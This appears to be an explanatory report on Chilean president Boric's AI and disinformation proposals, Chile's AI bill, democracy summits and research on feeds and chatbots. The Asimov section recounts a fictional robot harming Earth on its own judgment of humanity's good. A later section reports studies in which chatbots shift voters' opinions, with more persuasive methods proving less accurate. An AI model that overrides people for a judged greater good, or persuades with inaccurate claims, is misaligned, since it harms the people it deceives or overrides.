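- **Data audits** correspond to the principle of data governance and to a public authority's power to audit high-risk systems.
- **Traceability** comes closest to the principle of transparency and explainability. The European law goes further and makes high-risk systems keep automatic logs.

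The bill does less to address the loss of cultures, because a general chatbot that answers badly in Mapudungun would probably not count as high-risk. CNN Chile reports that the bill covers Chilean companies and foreign ones domiciled in Chile, which could leave some foreign developers beyond its direct reach. The maximum fine is 20,000 UTM (an inflation-linked Chilean unit), roughly US$1.5 million, which is very little for a large AI company.

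The Chamber has passed the bill, but Kast's government wants to replace the whole text. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, who attended the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, called Boric's version "incongruous", according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She prefers the examples of the United States and Singapore, which put more weight on investment and innovation. According to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026), experts warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

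The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for the government's replacement, which did not arrive. In early November 2026 it voted unanimously to proceed with the existing bill, which then went to the full Senate for a first vote. The committee set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments, including the government's.

A different law has come closer to putting human intervention into effect. Chile's 2024 data protection law gives people a right to human review of certain automated decisions, which would help a pensioner who lost a benefit because of an algorithm. The law was due to take effect in December 2026, but in October a Senate committee backed a bill to postpone it for a year to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The law also creates the data protection agency that would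 have punished violations of the AI law under Boric's original plan, as Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) explains.

### Asimov's zeroth law

The AI passage in Chile's text ends with a request that the Assembly remember "law 0" of robotics, from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which says that a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. It is uncertain whether Boric said this aloud. The UN summary omits it. Just Security quotes the line but calls it the first law. Someone reading Chile's text would have been unlikely to make that mistake, which is weak evidence that the quotation came from the speech as delivered. The UN's recording lasts almost 21 minutes, long enough for the whole text at Boric's usual pace.

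The text dates the law to the middle of the last century, which is only partly right. Asimov published his three laws in 1942, the first of which protects individual human beings. In his 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", a character extends that law to humanity as a whole. Asimov first called the extended version the "Zeroth Law" in the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, where it takes priority over the other three.

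As a rule for real systems, it leaves almost everything unspecified, including what counts as harm, who decides what is good for humanity, and how to weigh a present loss against a future gain. Asimov built the novel's ending on this problem. A robot named Giskard allows Earth to become slowly radioactive because he believes that driving people to other planets will benefit the species. He cannot be sure, and the uncertainty destroys him.

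The law also fits badly with the rest of Boric's passage. A rule that puts humanity above every individual could justify sacrificing a small culture for the general good, which is the opposite of what he wanted. Still, citing it was the closest he came to discussing harm to humanity as a whole. Guterres had gone further that morning, calling AI an existential threat alongside climate change. Boric proposed nothing specifically for such a danger, although the power to stop a system would be relevant if people could still use it.

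## Disinformation and democracy: the 2025 speech and the leaders' meetings

In his last speech to the Assembly, Boric spoke about lies told by people, above all politicians, but did not mention AI, algorithms or social media. Those subjects came up at a series of leaders' meetings on democracy, which he joined in 2024 and helped to run in 2025. The leaders promised to cooperate on making algorithms more transparent. The clearest result so far is a forum for exchanging experience.

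### Opinions and lies

On 23 September 2025, Boric told the Assembly that he could and should respect people who hold a different faith or who want higher or lower taxes. Lying was another matter, he said, all the more so when the speaker knows the claim is false, and lies had to be fought. He gave three examples and set a legitimate question beside each falsehood:

- People can argue about how to deal with global warming, or who is most responsible for it, but they cannot deny it.
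- They can discuss how the Nazis came to rule much of Europe, but they cannot deny the Holocaust.
- They can study a vaccine's side effects, but they cannot claim without evidence that vaccines cause autism.

With his first example, Boric was replying to something he said he had heard from the same podium that day. He did not name the speaker, but Donald Trump had just called climate change a "con job" there.

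The line between opinions and lies is harder to draw than Boric made it sound. A lie is normally a statement the speaker knows to be false, and many people who deny global warming believe what they say. In his examples, Boric separates opinions from lies by the evidence for a claim rather than the speaker's honesty. This matters much more if fighting a lie means punishing someone than if it means answering the claim. Germany can imprison people for denying the Holocaust, while the United States protects their right to deny it.

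Boric did not say which approach he preferred, though the rest of the speech suggests he wanted lies to be answered. He called for dialogue between people who see the world differently, and said its opposite was "lies and silence". He also listed unrestricted respect for freedom of expression among Chile's guiding principles.

### The leaders' meetings

Lula and Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, ran the first meeting, "In Defence of Democracy", in New York on 24 September 2024, the day Boric asked the Assembly for audits of AI. Boric criticized his own side. According to *Boric estraga festinha promovida por Lula em Nova York*, a report in Crusoé, a Brazilian magazine hostile to Lula, he began by asking about "ourselves" rather than the far right. He said left-wing governments should judge human rights abuses by one standard, whether the leader responsible was Benjamin Netanyahu, Nicolás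 Maduro, Daniel Ortega or Vladimir Putin. None of the remarks Crusoé quotes concern technology.

In their account of the discussion, Government of Brazil's *"Democracy is not a pact of silence," Lula says* (2024), the organizers wrote that advances in AI were amplifying extremist groups' use of digital technology to spread hate and disinformation. They wanted governments to respond jointly, with the "engagement of technology companies". Boric took a less friendly view of the companies in his speech to the Assembly the same day, when he dismissed self-regulation.

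Boric, Lula and Sánchez held a follow-up video call on 26 February 2025 with Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, and Uruguay's president-elect, Yamandú Orsi. In their joint statement, which the Spanish prime minister's office (La Moncloa) published as *Compromiso con la democracia y gobernanza global* (2025), the five leaders blamed the malicious use of social networks for feeding extremism and polarization. They said they had outlined joint actions but did not list any.

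The leaders met in Santiago on 21 July 2025, with Boric as host. In a joint article the day before, Lula da Silva, Boric and colleagues (2025) wrote that defending democracy meant making proposals as well as resisting. One of the seven initiatives in the declaration they agreed in Santiago, La Moncloa's *Declaración Reunión de Alto Nivel "Democracia Siempre"* (2025), covers international collaboration on "algorithmic transparency and data management" and technical cooperation on democratic digital governance. Observacom, a Latin American think tank that studies media regulation, took part in a working lunch with the presidents. Its *Progressive presidents commit to joint actions for algorithmic transparency* credits the think tank with raising the idea.

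This promise is weaker than the traceability Boric asked for in 2024. A company could claim to be transparent by publishing a description of how its system ranks posts, without keeping the records an outsider would need to check a particular result. The leaders set no minimum standard and no deadline.

In the Santiago declaration, the leaders also wrote that people can have different visions of the world but "facts cannot be falsified". Boric drew a similar distinction in his 2025 UN speech two months later. He may have contributed the line to the declaration as host, or taken it from the joint text.

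The group met again in New York on 24 September 2025, the day after his speech, and Boric moderated. La Moncloa's *High-Level Event "In Defence of Democracy. Fighting Against Extremism" Chairs' Summary* (2025) records a commitment to counter the risks of "the irresponsible use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but does not define irresponsible use. The leaders also received a letter of support from 44 Nobel laureates, sent by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's AI panel.

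At that meeting, Petro called for a global debate on the power of technology owners such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to MercoPress' *Progressive leaders gather to defend democracy and shared values* (2025). The article reports only one remark from Boric, that progressive politics makes countries more prosperous and socially just.

The commitments on algorithms and AI are therefore joint ones, and Boric's own reported remarks at these meetings barely touch on the subject. He came closest in Santiago, where La Nación quotes him as promising "concrete proposals to combat disinformation and inequality". Sánchez said there that algorithms should not manipulate people's opinions. But press reports quote only parts of what Boric said, and he had connected technology with democracy elsewhere, as in his call for limits in January 2025.

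### What came of the promises

Sánchez had offered to host the next meeting in Madrid, but it took place in Barcelona on 18 April 2026, five weeks after Boric left office. Boric attended and said that democracy "is not the natural state of things", according to Ara's *Reform the UN to confront Putin and Trump*. Kast's government had already left the group. The 22 signatories of the final declaration, La Moncloa's *Cuarta Reunión de la Iniciativa "En Defensa de la Democracia"* (2026), thanked Boric for his part in the initiative. Chile was not among them.

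The group lost one of its founders but has grown, with Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa signing in Barcelona. In the declaration, the group promised another meeting in New York in September 2026, but a limited search found no report that it happened.

In Barcelona the leaders launched a Roundtable on Digital Democracy, where governments are to compare their experience of digital regulation. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez* (2026) presents it as fulfilling the earlier Santiago commitment. That is fair, since the commitment was only to collaborate, but the declaration gives the roundtable no power to obtain information from a company.

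The signatories also urged countries to support centres for algorithmic transparency. The European Union has had one in Seville since 2023, but Chile has no equivalent. The Seville staff study how the largest platforms rank and recommend content, and help the European Commission enforce a law that lets it demand data from the companies and fine them.

Boric's government had detailed advice on disinformation well before the Santiago meeting. In May 2023 it set up a commission of academics, fact-checkers and civil society groups, which made 72 recommendations. These included asking social media companies to disclose information about misleading advertisements and to explain how their automated moderation works. In *Regulación de plataformas en Chile*, a policy brief for Derechos Digitales, Camacho (2026) found that the government had not fully implemented the recommendations. When asked in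 2024 what it had done about platforms, the government cited the National AI Policy, which covers algorithmic transparency in general but contains little on social media.

It gave much the same answer on 29 September 2025, five days after Boric moderated the New York meeting, and added that the recommendations were not binding. Derechos Digitales is not neutral, as one of its senior staff sat on the commission, but the evidence comes from the government's replies to freedom of information requests.

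Camacho attributes Chile's caution to Donald Trump's government, which has used tariffs to discourage other countries from regulating American technology companies. Chile has preferred to pursue the issue in international forums. A joint declaration is much less risky for a small country than a national law, because the country's own companies and trade alone would bear the consequences of such a law.

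### How feeds and chatbots could affect democratic debate

Social media companies decide what to show people by predicting how they will respond. For each post that could appear in a user's feed, the system estimates the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or share it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

Suppose a feed ranks posts by points, with one point for a like and ten for a reply (the figures are invented). A calm post about pensions has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, which gives 5 + 5 = 10 points per 100 views. An insulting post about the same reform has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, which gives 3 + 20 = 23. The feed ranks the insulting post first, although fewer people like it, even if nobody at the company favours insults.

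Generative AI makes false images, recordings and articles easy to produce, and a chatbot can argue with thousands of voters at once and adapt to each. As people learn how easy fakes are to make, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake.

The best recent evidence on feeds comes from experiments on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative. For instance, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans emphasize. People who switched the other way did not become less conservative, probably because they kept seeing posts from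 conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. Neither switch significantly affected how much people disliked the other party.

Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues did find an effect on partisan dislike when they changed the feed in a more targeted way. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), they recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign to install a browser extension. For ten days, the extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The shift is small, but the researchers compare it to about three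 years of change in how Americans feel about the other party.

These results are compatible because a time-ordered feed still contains plenty of hostile posts, so switching the algorithm off does not necessarily make a feed calmer. How a system handles hostile posts seems to matter more than whether it uses an algorithm. This supports disclosing what a system promotes, which is roughly what the leaders asked for in Santiago, though disclosure alone would not change anyone's feed.

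Chatbots can move opinions further. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

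But the participants in both studies had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and most voters will not seek out one that argues against their candidate. There is less evidence that AI content has been widespread in real campaigns. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major elections of 2024. Meta was reporting on its own platforms, though, and AI tools have improved a lot since. Still, the organizers of the 2024 meeting stated as fact that AI was amplifying extremism when the evidence was thin. The evidence is now stronger on how AI can affect opinions than on how it has affected elections, and none of these experiments took place in Latin America.

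### The risk of censorship

Governments that fight falsehood may end up silencing their opponents. In 2022, Turkey made spreading false information a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, and prosecutors have used the law against journalists. This danger exists even when officials act in good faith, because they judge claims about their own record and will tend to find their critics' mistakes more serious than their own.

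Chile had already debated this question before Boric took office. In 2021, a group of senators proposed a bill that would have held internet users responsible for spreading "manifestly false" information and platforms responsible for whatever their users posted. Camacho recounts that academics and civil society groups attacked it as a threat to free expression, partly because nobody could reliably define "manifestly false". A company liable for every post also has a strong reason to delete anything doubtful. The bill stalled in April 2022 after the Supreme Court criticized it as vague.

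In Santiago, Sánchez described an alliance of oligarchs and the far right as an "international of hatred and lies". When heads of government say they will fight disinformation and also accuse their political rivals of producing it, conservatives can reasonably ask who will decide what is false. But conservatives are victims of disinformation too. The same month, Evelyn Matthei, a right-wing candidate for president of Chile, complained of an online campaign that falsely suggested she had Alzheimer's disease.

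Defenders of the meetings can reply that the leaders promised transparency and cooperation, and did not promise to remove content. This is true of the Santiago declaration, and Boric's commitment to free expression is consistent with it. Making a company explain its ranking system doesn't silence anyone, and it can also protect dissidents by helping them find out whether a platform is hiding their posts.

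However, the declarations do not limit what the signatories do at home, and some of them want to go further than transparency. Lula said the five leaders in Santiago had agreed on the need to regulate digital platforms, according to Jalisco TV. AP's *Progressive leaders rally in Barcelona to defend the traditional liberal order* (2026) reports that Sánchez argued there for regulating social media to stop the spread of hate speech and disinformation. While Lula was hosting the first meeting in New York, X was unavailable in Brazil. The Supreme Court had blocked it for refusing to suspend certain accounts and to appoint a legal representative, a decision Lula defended.

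The texts also leave out the safeguards that would make the reply convincing. The leaders did not define disinformation or promise that independent courts would review orders to remove posts. They also did not commit to publishing their own governments' requests to platforms, although officials can get a post taken down with a private message, without using any law. They asked for transparency about algorithms, but a government could fully provide that and still quietly suppress criticism.
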